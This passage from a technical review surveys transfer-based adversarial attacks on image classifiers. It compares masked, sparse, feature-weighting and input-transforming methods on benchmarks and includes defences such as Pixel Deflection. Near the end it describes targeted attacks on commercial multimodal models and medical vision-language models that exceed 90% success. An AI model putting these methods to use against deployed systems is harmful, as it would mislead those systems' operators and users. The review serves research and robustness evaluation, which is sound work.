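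Both need a network whose internals the attacker can see. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by taking its mask from a salient object detector, a network trained to mark whatever stands out in a picture. The marked region covered about 35% of the image. The attack divides the image into blocks and tries raising or lowering the pixel values in the part of each block inside the mask by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then splits the most influential block into smaller ones and repeats the process, down to single pixels if necessary.

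To see what the mask contributed, they ran the same search on 1,000 images inside the salient region, outside it and without any restriction, with Inception-v3 as the victim:

| Where the search may act | Success (%) | Average queries | Pixels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 93.6 | 1,958 | 3.8 |
| Outside it | 78.2 | 3,128 | 6.5 |
| Whole image | 95.5 | 2,563 | 4.2 |

As in the few-pixel results, the attack did worse when confined to the background, even though the background was larger than the object. The unrestricted search produced nearly the same perturbations as the search restricted to the object, so it mostly changed pixels on the object even without the mask, and the mask mainly reduced the number of queries.

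A transfer attacker gets no such guidance, so a good mask could be more useful, but Dai and colleagues tested only with queries. *Sensitive region aware black box adversarial attacks* (2023) also tested only with queries, and reports 96.43% success on ImageNet while changing fewer than 20% of the pixels. Dai and colleagues do mention two earlier transfer attacks with masks from Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, but object that both the perturbation and the mask then depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. A salient object detector solves this problem for the mask, though not for the perturbation, because its mask depends on neither classifier. A transfer attacker could use one without sending a query.

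### Sparse attacks that transfer

Sparse attacks limit how many pixels can change (an L0 budget), so they also leave most of the image untouched. However, the optimiser chooses the pixels, which need not lie on the object. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) studied how such perturbations transfer and interpreted the results as a sign that networks share semantic information. He, Wang and colleagues (2021) later found weak transfer in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*. They ran SparseFool with its default settings on an Inception-v3 surrogate. It fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images by changing 0.26% of the pixels, but fooled a ResNet-50 on only 7.34%.

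He and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An attack that looks for the fewest pixels needed to fool one network on one image stops at pixels that matter to that network alone. They therefore trained a perturbation generator on the whole ImageNet training set. It has two outputs, which it multiplies pixel by pixel:

$$\delta=r\odot m$$

Here *r* is the amount each value changes, and *m* is a region mask of zeros and ones. A penalty on the sum of *m* keeps the number of changed pixels low. Rounding the mask's continuous values to zeros and ones blocks the gradient, so during training the generator rounds a random half of the mask and leaves the rest continuous so that gradients can pass through it.

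With no limit on the size of each change, this generator altered 0.46% of the pixels and fooled the ResNet-50 on 63.76% of images. GreedyFool, an earlier sparse attack, changed 0.67% of the pixels and fooled it on 15.09% of images. However, GreedyFool did better with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, fooling Inception-v3 on 29.12% of images compared with 25.90% for the generator.

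Another experiment in the paper suggests that the gain came from the training rather than from better-chosen pixels. When He and colleagues fitted the same architecture separately to each test image, sparsity stayed the same (0.47%). Success on the surrogate rose from 61.24% to 87.07%, but success on the ResNet-50 fell from 63.76% to 43.97%. The amount of training data alone accounted for this difference of about 20 percentage points in transfer.

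They also varied the number of changed pixels, limiting every change to 10 levels out of 255. The surrogate was Inception-v3. The numbers are success rates in per cent, and the top row shows results for a different generator, which perturbs the whole image.

| Pixels changed | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.0 | 95.9 | 83.8 |
| 39.3% | 86.8 | 90.5 | 76.8 |
| 27.5% | 70.9 | 75.8 | 54.3 |
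| 14.5% | 45.3 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| 8.0% | 32.8 | 36.0 | 20.6 |

An attacker can apparently leave out 60% of the pixels with little loss of transfer, and He and colleagues infer that many changes in a dense attack are redundant. Transfer drops steeply when fewer than 40% of the pixels are perturbed. A hard mask over a small object would fall in that range wherever the object is.

Two other results suggest that sparse perturbations can transfer without following the object. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) computes one perturbation for all images and limits it to 5% of the pixels. Because these pixels are in the same positions in every image, the perturbation cannot follow the object. The attack fooled most of the ten tested architectures on at least half of the images and also transferred well between them.

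*Sparse-PGD* (2024) perturbs 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about 2% of it. One version of the attack, computed using only a ResNet-18, fooled that network on 52.7% of images and a VGG-11 on 56.7%. A victim model that is fooled more often than the surrogate is probably just fragile. Twenty random pixels with extreme colours might also fool the VGG-11 fairly often, so the 56.7% is hard to interpret without that baseline.

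### Masked transfer attacks since 2025

Tests that compare foreground, background and random masks on an unseen victim model are hard to find, even in recent work. The newer transfer attacks choose their regions for reasons other than transferability. *When Background Matters* (2026) attacks medical vision-language models, which answer questions about scans. It repeatedly crops the image at random and pushes the features of each crop towards those of a chosen target image, using several versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as surrogates. It perturbs only the largest square patches of background, to leave the diagnostically important area untouched. This choice does not imply that perturbing the background transfers better than perturbing the organ would.

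*Everywhere Attack* (2025) takes the opposite approach for targeted attacks. It divides the image into a grid, picks several blocks at random, and for each one makes a copy of the image with everything else blank. It then optimises the perturbation on the copies and the full image together, so that each block should produce the target label on its own. If the victim model is insensitive to one region, another may still work. This is a reason to spread a perturbation out, and it fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a modern network can often recognise an object from any of several sets of patches.

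*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026) generates images in which the main subject stays intact and a visually secondary region, the "carrier", suggests the target class. The target appeared among an unseen model's top five guesses for 7.23% of images when the carrier was unrelated to the target, and for 34.23% when it was related. The region played the same role in both cases, so the increase must come from what the attacker put there. On the model that the attack had fooled, blanking out the carrier removed the target label in 597 of 1,130 successful attacks. The label remained in the other 47%, so success did not always depend on the carrier. These images contain visible new content, however, so the figures are weak evidence about faint perturbations.

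### A smaller region is also a smaller budget

Masks bring a confound that affects most of these comparisons. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has *N* = 150,528 values. If each may move by 16/255, the largest possible L2 norm of the perturbation is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{N}=\frac{16}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 24.3$$

If a mask leaves only a share *a* of the pixels free, this limit falls to ε√(*aN*). When a quarter of the image is free, the limit is 12.2, half the whole-image value of 24.3, and the attacker would have to raise ε to 32/255 to restore the original limit. Adding a mask while keeping ε at 16/255 therefore changes both the location and the energy of the perturbation.

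Dai and colleagues confined the Parsimonious Attack, an existing query attack, to the salient region, which covered 35.5% of the pixels. The unmasked attack shifts every value by 0.05, which gives an L2 norm of 22.17 on a 256 by 256 image. The mask reduced the norm to 13.5, close to the 13.2 that the smaller area predicts. With 10,000 queries, the success rate fell from 98.5% to 96.0%. The mask therefore lowered success slightly at equal L-infinity, but the masked attack also used 39% less L2, and it might have had the higher success rate at equal L2.

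Goodfellow's linear model gives a rough idea of how much the choice of budget matters. In that model, a sign attack moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights in the region it perturbs. If the region covers a share *a* of the pixels and holds a share *s* of the total absolute weight, a masked attack has *s* times the effect of an unmasked one at equal L-infinity. At equal L2, the masked attack can use a larger step, ε/√*a*, so it has *s*/√*a* times the effect. Perturbing a quarter of the pixels is therefore more effective than perturbing the whole image at equal L2 only if those pixels hold more than half of the weight.

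Nishankar and colleagues supply values to try this with. In their photographs the object covered 18% of the picture and, on a ResNet-50, received 44% of the plain gradient map. If the gradient stands in for the weights, the estimates are:

| Region | Share of pixels | L2 limit at 16/255 | ε for an L2 of 24.3 | Effect at equal L-infinity | Effect at equal L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 24.3 | 16/255 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
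| Object | 18% | 10.3 | 37.7/255 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| Background | 82% | 22.0 | 17.7/255 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Random 18% | 18% | 10.3 | 37.7/255 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

For the same network, perturbing the background is more effective than perturbing the object at equal L-infinity, but much less effective at equal L2. The exception is ViT-B/16, where the object received only 30% of the gradient and the background stays slightly ahead even at equal L2 (0.77 against 0.71). These estimates are for a surrogate, rely on an assumption that real networks violate, and don't predict transfer. They do show that a paper could report either region as better depending on the budget it chose.

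The random mask is the most useful control. When it has the same area as the object, it has the same L-infinity, L2 and L0 limits. If perturbations confined to the object still transfer better, the location must be responsible. The random mask should also have a similar shape, such as the outline of an object from another photograph, because scattered pixels and a solid patch affect a convolutional network differently. Using several random masks per image would average out lucky placements.

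A fair test also needs the inverse mask, which perturbs only the background. The background is usually larger than the object, so this mask should be compared with a random mask of the same size. The experimenter should report every mask at equal L-infinity and at equal L2, scale the step size with ε, and keep the surrogate, the optimiser and the number of steps the same. Equal L2 has a practical limit, because a shift of 38 levels is easy to see and many values will reach pure black or white before shifting that far. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) deliberately gives the background a larger budget than the object.

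When the object is smaller than the background and both have the same L-infinity limit, an attack on the object uses less energy, so if it still works better, the result is strong. If the attack on the background works better, the background's size may be the only reason. By this standard, the few-pixel experiments of Wang and colleagues and the salient-region test of Dai and colleagues are decent evidence that the object is more sensitive. Both also tested the inverse region, and neither gave the object a larger budget. But neither tested a random mask, and both attacked a model they could query.

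### Defences built on the same split

If attacks disturb the background as much as the object while the classifier relies mostly on the object, a defender can damage the background with little harm to classification. Prakash and colleagues built Pixel Deflection on this reasoning. The defence replaces a randomly chosen pixel with another from a small square around it, repeating this about 100 times per image. Such a small amount of natural-looking noise barely affects classifiers, but it can disrupt a carefully tuned perturbation.

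Prakash and colleagues use a saliency map to steer the replacements away from the object. Because the attack has probably changed the top class, a map for that class could highlight the wrong thing. They therefore combine the class activation maps of the five most probable classes, halving the weight at each rank. They replace a pixel only if its map value is below a random number between 0 and 1. With this rule, they replace a pixel on the dog's face with a value of 0.9 in 10% of draws and a pixel in the grass with a value of 0.1 in 90% of draws. Finally, they remove noise by shrinking small wavelet coefficients, which describe fine detail at several scales.

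On ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, FGSM cut accuracy to 20.0% and the defence restored it to 79.9%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the defence raised accuracy from 4.8% to 92.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.7 points. Most of the benefit came from adding noise, and the map contributed little. Random replacement without the map or the wavelet step repaired 73.5% of the images fooled by FGSM, 88.0% of those fooled by iterative FGSM and 93.1% of those fooled by Carlini–Wagner. Adding the map raised these figures to 74.6%, 91.2% and 95.2%, but lowered the figure for DeepFool from 91.4% to 91.1%.

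All these attackers computed their perturbations on the undefended network, without knowing about the defence. Prakash and colleagues hoped that an attacker who did know would fail, because pixel replacement has no usable gradient. But Athalye and Carlini reported later in 2018 that existing techniques for getting around such obstacles reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%.

Rothberg and colleagues derived a defence, localized adversarial training, from their background attack. At every training step, they run PGD on each training image, keep the perturbation only outside the middle of the picture, and train the network to give the correct label. This should teach the network to ignore the background. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs every pixel and tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. They hoped to avoid this loss by leaving the object unperturbed.

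They measured the result by the classifier's loss, where lower is better. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ordinary adversarial training raised the loss by 88.9%, while the localized version lowered it by 1.63%. The corresponding figures for MNIST were a rise of 39.9% and a fall of 4.35%. The improvements are small enough that they could be variation between training runs. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 results were:

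| Training | Background attack | Whole-image attack |
|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 2.96 | 54.00 |
| Localized | 0.23 | 45.37 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 0.52 | 2.34 |

Localized training gave the best protection against background attacks but very little against an attack on the whole image. On MNIST, however, it worked against both, with a loss of 0.55 under the whole-image attack compared with 68.19 for the untrained defence, though a handwritten digit on a black background is a much easier case. Rothberg and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against their defence, but on CIFAR-10 an attacker would hardly need one, because perturbing the object as well as the background is enough.

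## Weighting object features or hiding regions while the perturbation is computed

Unlike attacks that use a hard mask to restrict which pixels may change, the attacks below can change every pixel and use regions only while computing the gradient. Some target the features most important to the surrogate's prediction, such as those of a dog's head, because the victim may rely on them too. Others take the opposite approach and hide the head during the computation, so that the perturbation also works on a victim that relies on the legs.

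### Attacking the saliency map

The most literal version of the first idea attacks the saliency map. The Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA) adds a term for the surrogate's Grad-CAM map *H* to the usual loss:

$$\max_{x'}\ L(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,\|H(x')-H(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The loss now rises when the classification gets worse and when the map moves away from the clean photograph's map. λ sets the balance between the two. In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the dog's map had 2.0 and 0 in the top row and 0.8 and 0 in the bottom row. If the perturbation changes the top row to 0.5 and 1.0 and leaves the bottom row unchanged, the added term is 1.5² + 1.0² = 3.25.

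Attack on Attention replaces the standard classification loss with one based on the classifier's heat map. Chen argues in a 2020 bachelor's thesis, *Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability*, that classifiers with different structures produce similar heat maps, so a perturbation that scatters one classifier's map should scatter the others' too. Switching to the map-based loss increased the transfer rate by 10% to 15%. The attack fooled each of 12 unseen classifiers more than 85% of the time when combined with existing methods for improving transfer, so this second figure doesn't measure the map's contribution alone.

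In one example, Chen computed a perturbation for a photograph of a salamander on VGG-19, and the heat map of another network, DenseNet-121, scattered as well. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because such a heat map depends on the class scores and almost any successful attack would change it. The scattering may result from the wrong answer rather than cause it.

### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

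In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) propose FIA, which attacks a network's features. They assume that a network learns features of the object, which other networks share, along with "noisy" features that help only that network. Earlier feature attacks disturbed both kinds alike, while FIA tries to tell them apart using only the surrogate model.

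The attacker first makes *N* copies of the clean photograph and blacks out random pixels in each. This destroys fine detail but keeps shapes and broad textures. For each copy, the attacker computes how much every value in one intermediate feature map *F* raises the score *s* of the true class. Adding up these gradients gives the weights:

$$W=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial s(x\odot B_n)}{\partial F(x\odot B_n)}$$

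*B*<sub>n</sub> is the *n*th random mask, and *C* is the L2 norm of the sum, so the squared weights add up to 1. Gradients that belong to the object should be similar in every masked copy and remain in the sum, while those that reflect a peculiarity of the surrogate should vary between copies and mostly cancel out. FIA gives every cell of every channel its own weight, whereas Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight.

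This example uses three features and three masked copies of a dog image. The first feature responds to the dog's head, the second to an edge in the grass, and the third to cat-like whiskers, which lower the "dog" score.

| Feature | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| Grass edge | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Whiskers | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.31 |

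The L2 norm of the three sums is √(1.44 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 1.3, and dividing each sum by it gives the weights. The grass edge has more than twice the gradient of the head in the first copy alone, but only a quarter of the head's gradient after the addition.

The attacker then minimises the weighted sum of the features, Σ *W* ⊙ *F*(*x′*), using MI-FGSM steps but moving against the gradient. If the activations for the head, grass edge and whiskers are 5, 6 and 2, the sum starts at 0.92 × 5 + 0.23 × 6 − 0.31 × 2, or about 5.4. Lowering the head feature by 2 reduces the sum by about 1.8, while lowering the grass edge by 2 reduces it by about 0.5 and raising the whiskers by 2 reduces it by about 0.6. The perturbation therefore mainly suppresses the head feature, though it may change pixels anywhere in the image to do so.

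Wang, Guo and colleagues compared this with two attacks on the same kind of features. NRDM moves all features as far as possible from their clean values. FDA lowers features that are above the average activation at their position and raises those below it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rates on six unseen convolutional networks were:

| Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 37 |
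| FDA | 33 |
| NRDM | 44 |
| FIA | 74 |
| FIA with patch-wise noise and random resizing | 82 |

The 30-point gap between NRDM and FIA shows that FIA's weights matter, but it doesn't quite show that attacking the object matters. NRDM rewards changing a feature in any direction, while the sign of each FIA weight determines whether the attack lowers or raises that feature. Some of the gain could come from setting the direction of change rather than from targeting the object's features.

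The last row of the table adds two techniques that don't use feature importance. Without FIA, they reach 61% on the same networks. Adding them to FIA raises its result by 8 points, so weighting features and changing the input can be usefully combined, even if the ideas behind them conflict.

### Changing the weights

Most of FIA's successors keep its loss and change how they compute *W*. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) addresses a weakness of plain gradients, which measure only the effect of a very small change at the current image. A feature that contributed heavily to the score can still have a gradient near zero, because slightly more of it would no longer raise the score. NAA instead adds up each neuron's contribution along a straight path of images, as Integrated Gradients does. A later version, DANAA, uses a curved path.

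The Random Patch Attack (RPA) hides patches of various sizes instead of the single pixels that FIA drops. A patch can cover the dog's eye completely, whereas the eye is still recognisable when only some of its pixels are black. With the eye hidden, the surrogate has to rely on other evidence, which the gradients then highlight. RPA therefore combines the two opposed ideas, because its weights mark important features but are averaged over many versions of the picture in which some of the usual evidence is missing.

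FIA computes its weights once, on the clean photograph, so they become outdated as the perturbation grows. FMAA updates them at every iteration and, like MI-FGSM, keeps part of the old value. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) takes its weights from the intermediate images of an I-FGSM attack. It also treats positive and negative weights separately, aiming to suppress features specific to the surrogate and amplify those that transfer.

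### Hiding, shuffling and bending the picture

The Learnable Patch-wise Mask (LPM) is the most direct example of hiding regions. It searches for patches that are highly informative for the surrogate in particular and removes them from the image before computing the gradient. It evolves the masks using differential evolution, the same method the few-pixel attacks use. MaskBlock hides every block in turn, without a search.

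Other attacks keep the whole image but rearrange its parts. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them randomly and rotates them. If the dog's head is in the top left quarter, in one copy it may end up at the bottom right, slightly tilted, next to a piece of grass. The attacker computes the gradient on this copy, then reverses the rotation and shuffle so that the gradient for the tilted ear goes to the ear's original position. Because the attacker averages the gradients over several copies, the perturbation on the head has to work wherever the head is and whatever is next to it. BSR is meant to make the heat maps of different models more consistent, so its design is also based on reasoning about regions.

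The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA) keeps the image's blocks in place and applies a separate random transformation to each, such as flipping one and darkening the next. This roughly preserves the overall structure of an object like a dog while varying its parts independently.

The Deformation-Constrained Warping Attack (DeCoWA) smoothly stretches and bends the whole image instead of dividing it into blocks, and it limits how far any part can move. A warp might enlarge the dog's muzzle and narrow its ears. DeCoWA uses such variations to imitate how different models rely on different regions.

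Like MaskBlock's blank squares, all of these changes exist only in the copies used to compute the gradient, not in the image sent to the victim model.

### Random crops against commercial models

Cropping also hides regions by removing everything outside the crop. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li and colleagues (2025) made targeted attacks on commercial multimodal models, which take images as well as text, by aligning random crops of the altered image with a target image. They reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *When Background Matters* used random crops in the same way on medical scans and restricted the perturbation to the background.

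Random crops favour no region, so these results do not show that perturbing one part of a picture transfers better than perturbing another. Cropping alone probably doesn't explain the high rates. The Self-Universality attack, a targeted attack on classifiers, optimises the full picture together with a random crop of it, while making their features more similar. In the 2026 benchmark it reached the target label on 100% of images for its ResNet-50 surrogate, but on an average of 3.4% for the other models. Li and colleagues used a different surrogate, different victims and a different definition of success, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

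### Both ideas on one benchmark

The benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues is the best available comparison because it runs most of the attacks described above under the same settings. It uses 1,000 224 by 224 pixel photographs, a ResNet-50 surrogate, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. Attacks that change the loss or the input use MI-FGSM for their steps unless their own method replaces it.

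Seven of the victims are ordinary classifiers: three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformer-type networks (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five are defences. AT is a network trained on adversarial examples. HGD and NRP use a trained network to clean the picture before it is classified, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images. RS, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the picture and picks the most common label.

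The benchmark's published averages include the surrogate, which almost every attack fools. They are 38.3% for MI-FGSM, 39.7% for LPM, 41.8% for MaskBlock, 71.1% for SIA, 74.0% for BSR, 74.4% for DeCoWA and 91.2% for OPS. Without the surrogate, MI-FGSM's average falls to 33.1%. Some published averages for the feature attacks also don't match the individual scores. For example, FIA's published average is 38.6%, but its thirteen scores average 41.0%. The averages below are therefore recalculated from the individual scores, with the surrogate in a separate column.

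| Attack | What it changes | Surrogate | Seven ordinary victims | Five defences | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing | 99.6 | 19.6 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 99.9 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| ATA | Loss: Grad-CAM map | 99.8 | 19.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| FIA | Loss: weights from dropped pixels | 98.0 | 39.4 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| NAA | Loss: weights from a path | 84.7 | 40.4 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
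| RPA | Loss: weights from hidden patches | 95.1 | 65.3 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| BFA | Loss: weights from intermediate images | 98.4 | 80.7 | 52.3 | 68.9 |
| LPM | Input: hides selected patches | 98.6 | 36.7 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| MaskBlock | Input: hides blocks in turn | 100.0 | 39.9 | 32.8 | 36.9 |
| SIA | Input: transforms each block | 99.4 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 68.8 |
| BSR | Input: shuffles and rotates blocks | 99.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 | 71.9 |
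| DeCoWA | Input: warps the picture | 92.6 | 81.8 | 60.5 | 72.9 |
| DIM | Input: resizes and pads the picture | 98.7 | 50.9 | 38.1 | 45.6 |
| STM | Input: mixes in another style | 97.5 | 79.3 | 59.3 | 70.9 |
| OPS | Input and surrogate: random operators | 99.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 90.4 |

Neither weighting object features nor hiding regions is clearly better. FIA and MaskBlock, which are fairly pure versions of the two approaches, differ by less than one point over the twelve victim models. BFA and SIA, which are much stronger, differ by 0.1 points. Methods within each family differ far more than the two families do.

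Perturbations that attack the saliency map itself transfer poorly. ATA's scores are so close to I-FGSM's that Wang, Ge and colleagues may have run it without momentum, in which case the map term added almost nothing. Among perturbation generators, one trained partly to shift the surrogate's attention maps (ADA) averages 42% on the twelve victims, while one trained to push feature maps apart (LTP) averages 73%. The two generators differ in other ways, but none of these results suggests that shifting the map is a good way to make a perturbation transfer.

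FIA's gain over MI-FGSM is also much smaller in the benchmark than in FIA's original paper. With a ResNet-152 as surrogate and Inception-v3 as victim, Wang, Guo and colleagues found that FIA raised success from 57.2% to 85.3%. In the benchmark, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and the same type of victim, it rises from 37.4% to 40.2%. The surrogate's depth could matter, as could the attacker's choice of layer for the weights, since a given choice suits some networks better than others. Wang, Ge and colleagues also note that recent versions of the standard ResNet weights come from training with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so two experiments that use a "ResNet-50" can have different surrogates.

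### Results against defences

The averages over defences combine very different results. Against the adversarially trained network, I-FGSM scores 39.7%, BSR 44.8%, DeCoWA 50.5% and OPS 60.9%. BSR beats I-FGSM by only five points there, though it does far better than I-FGSM on ordinary victims. Against HGD, success rises from 5.9% for I-FGSM to 84.7% for BSR and 90.1% for DeCoWA. HGD appears to remove only weakly transferable perturbations.

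The ranking of attacks can also reverse depending on the victim, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim can't simply choose the attack at the top of a table. TIM, which smooths the gradient so that the perturbation works on slightly shifted pictures, scores lower than MI-FGSM on ordinary victims (31.1% versus 34.3%) but higher against DiffPure (32.3% versus 13.3%). This may be because smoothing the gradient produces a coarser perturbation, which is harder to clean away. BSR does better than DeCoWA on three of the four transformer-type victims, by 16 points on PiT, but DeCoWA does better on average against defences.

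### Unequal comparisons

Wang, Ge and colleagues found that many published improvements disappear when attacks are tested under the same settings. Several gradient-based attacks, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, do worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method that steadies the gradient by sampling around the image. Several attacks that change the input had been compared with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker, rather than with earlier attacks that also change the input. Some of these newer attacks do worse than DEM, which only combines resized copies of the image.

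The masking attacks LPM and MaskBlock improve on MI-FGSM by 1.7 and 3.8 points. DIM improves on it by 12.4 points by randomly resizing the whole picture and padding the edges, without selecting any regions. Comparing a masking attack only with MI-FGSM could therefore show a gain but hide the fact that a simpler change to the input gives at least three times as much. With 1,000 images, a success rate of 40% on one victim has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a small advantage on a single model is weak evidence that an attack transfers better.

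Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only within a category, because attacks from different categories can be combined. Comparing FIA with BSR is a poor way to choose between them if an attacker can use both. It's still reasonable to compare how much each adds to MI-FGSM, provided they use similar amounts of computation. The benchmark doesn't ensure this, because it fixes the number of steps at ten but not the number of gradients per step. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, as does FIA after the initial batch for its weights. Attacks that average over many transformed copies compute one for each copy. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out this extra computation and ask future papers to report it. Until they do, we can't rule out that some of the advantage of shuffling and warping comes from averaging more gradients.

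### Targeted attacks

The ranking changes again for targeted attacks, which the benchmark runs for 300 steps. BFA, the best feature attack in the table above, averages a 2.5% success rate on the twelve victims. It reaches only 24.8% on its own surrogate, so it usually fails even when it doesn't have to transfer. Suppressing a dog's features makes the label "dog" less likely, but it doesn't add the features of a target class such as "ostrich".

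Feature weighting for targeted attacks therefore needs a second set of weights. FFT starts from an image that an existing attack has altered, then strengthens features of the target class and suppresses those of the original class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) builds on this method and computes both sets of weights from randomly masked copies, as FIA does. It also blurs the weights slightly, on the grounds that the regions a convolutional network uses tend to be clustered, and it uses the whole sequence of images produced during fine-tuning. FFT averages 6.3% on the twelve victims in the benchmark.

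Everywhere Attack, which places the target's features in many blocks of the image, has an average success rate of 36.4%, the highest of the input-changing attacks designed for targeted attacks. BSR and DeCoWA reach about 17%. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks and learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step, averages 53.0%. Covering many regions therefore works better than most methods, but a well-chosen mixture of transformations works better still. Against the adversarially trained network, Everywhere Attack and L2T each succeed on 0.2% of images.

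### How much of the gain comes from regions

Some attacks that don't work with regions are also strong. STM mixes the photograph with a version of it in another artistic style, which changes colours and textures across the whole picture. It averages 70.9%, between SIA and BSR. OPS applies random operators and random perturbations while computing the gradient. It uses no region map, yet it beats every other attack in the table by at least 17 points. Working with regions is one of several ways to vary the input. STM and OPS, like BSR and DeCoWA, compute gradients on many different versions of the input, so the perturbation cannot depend on the details of any one version.

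Transforming parts of a picture separately seems to help. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that it works better than transforming the whole picture, and SIA, BSR and DeCoWA all perform much better than DIM. However, local transformations also produce many more different copies than resizing does. Cutting a picture into four blocks and shuffling them gives 24 arrangements before any rotation. The benefit could come from the number of different copies, whether or not the cuts follow the object.

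Comparing RPA with FIA comes closer to testing the effect of regions alone. As the benchmark describes them, the two methods differ mainly in the size of what they hide when computing the weights. RPA, which hides patches, scores 21 points higher than FIA, which drops pixels. This is decent evidence that weights should reflect what the surrogate uses when a whole part is missing. It fits the finding of Jiang and colleagues that a modern network can often recognise an object from several separate sets of patches, since an attack has to damage all of them.

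There is less evidence that selecting the right region helps. LPM searches for the patches to hide, but it scores slightly lower than MaskBlock, which hides one block after another. Another attack, ANA, adds masks and a small network to make the surrogate concentrate on critical regions, and averages 33.0%, no better than plain MI-FGSM. Neither comparison isolates the effect of region choice, because the attacks also differ in other ways.

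A clean test would compare FIA with a version that randomly shuffles its weights among the cells of the feature map, or compare hiding blocks chosen by saliency with hiding the same number chosen at random. The benchmark includes neither comparison. It also has no attack that uses a hard mask to restrict the perturbation to the object or the background, so even a large gain in its table doesn't show which pixels the attacker should change.

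## Keeping the object's semantics intact

An attack may preserve the object's semantics for a viewer, in a perturbation generator's feature maps, or in the transformed copies that supply the gradients, as SIA does by changing the image block by block. Whether the object stays recognisable affects whether a viewer notices the attack, which has no obvious connection with transfer. The claim about generators is that a perturbation should transfer to more unseen models if the generator's features keep the object's outline.

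### Unequal budgets for the object and the background

Most attacks keep the object recognisable to a viewer by keeping every change small. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes keeping the changes small only where people look. Its dual-perturbation attack solves

$$\max_\delta\ L(f(x+\delta),y)+\lambda S(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|M\odot\delta\|\le\varepsilon_F,\ \ \|(1-M)\odot\delta\|\le\varepsilon_B$$

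The mask *M* is 1 on the foreground and 0 on the background. It comes either from a segmentation of the image or from the attention map of DeepGaze II, a network that predicts where people look, thresholded halfway between the map's lowest and highest values. The background budget ε<sub>B</sub> is larger than the foreground budget. *S* is the share of a viewer's attention that DeepGaze II predicts will fall on the foreground. If noise in the grass lowers the dog's share from 0.8 to 0.6, the attacker's objective worsens by 0.2λ, so the optimisation favours noise that doesn't draw attention.

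One of the paper's examples allows changes of up to 4/255 on the foreground and 20/255 on the background. If each covers half the image, the background can account for 96% of the perturbation's squared L2 norm. A viewer might tolerate this because, in another example, changes of up to 40/255 around a group of bears leave the bears easy to see, while the same changes on the bears make them hard to identify.

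The attack defeats classifiers trained to resist ordinary PGD, but this is a white-box result, because the attack is a version of PGD that uses the target classifier's own gradients. In the ImageNet experiments, the L2 limit for training against the attack was 2 on the foreground and 20 on the background. The extra perturbation energy could explain much of the attack's strength, regardless of where it was applied. The background gets the larger limit because viewers look at it less, which is no reason to expect better transfer.

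### Distances that follow human perception

Another way to protect the object's appearance is to replace the pixel budget with a distance that agrees better with human judgement. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, use a distance based on the features of a pretrained VGG network:

$$D(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\omega_l\odot\big(\hat F^l_{hw}(x)-\hat F^l_{hw}(x')\big)\big\|^2$$

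Here *F̂*<sup>l</sup> is the normalised feature map of layer *l*, *H* and *W* are its height and width, and ω weights its channels. A gentle change in lighting across a dog's flank can alter thousands of pixel values substantially while barely changing these features. A limit on this distance therefore permits changes that a tight pixel budget would forbid.

Demiguise adds this distance to existing attacks. The version built on Carlini–Wagner minimises λ*D* plus a term that stays positive until the classifier gives the wrong answer. The resulting perturbations are large and often look like changes in lighting or contrast. Wang, Wu and colleagues claim that viewers don't notice them, but support this with example images rather than a test on viewers.

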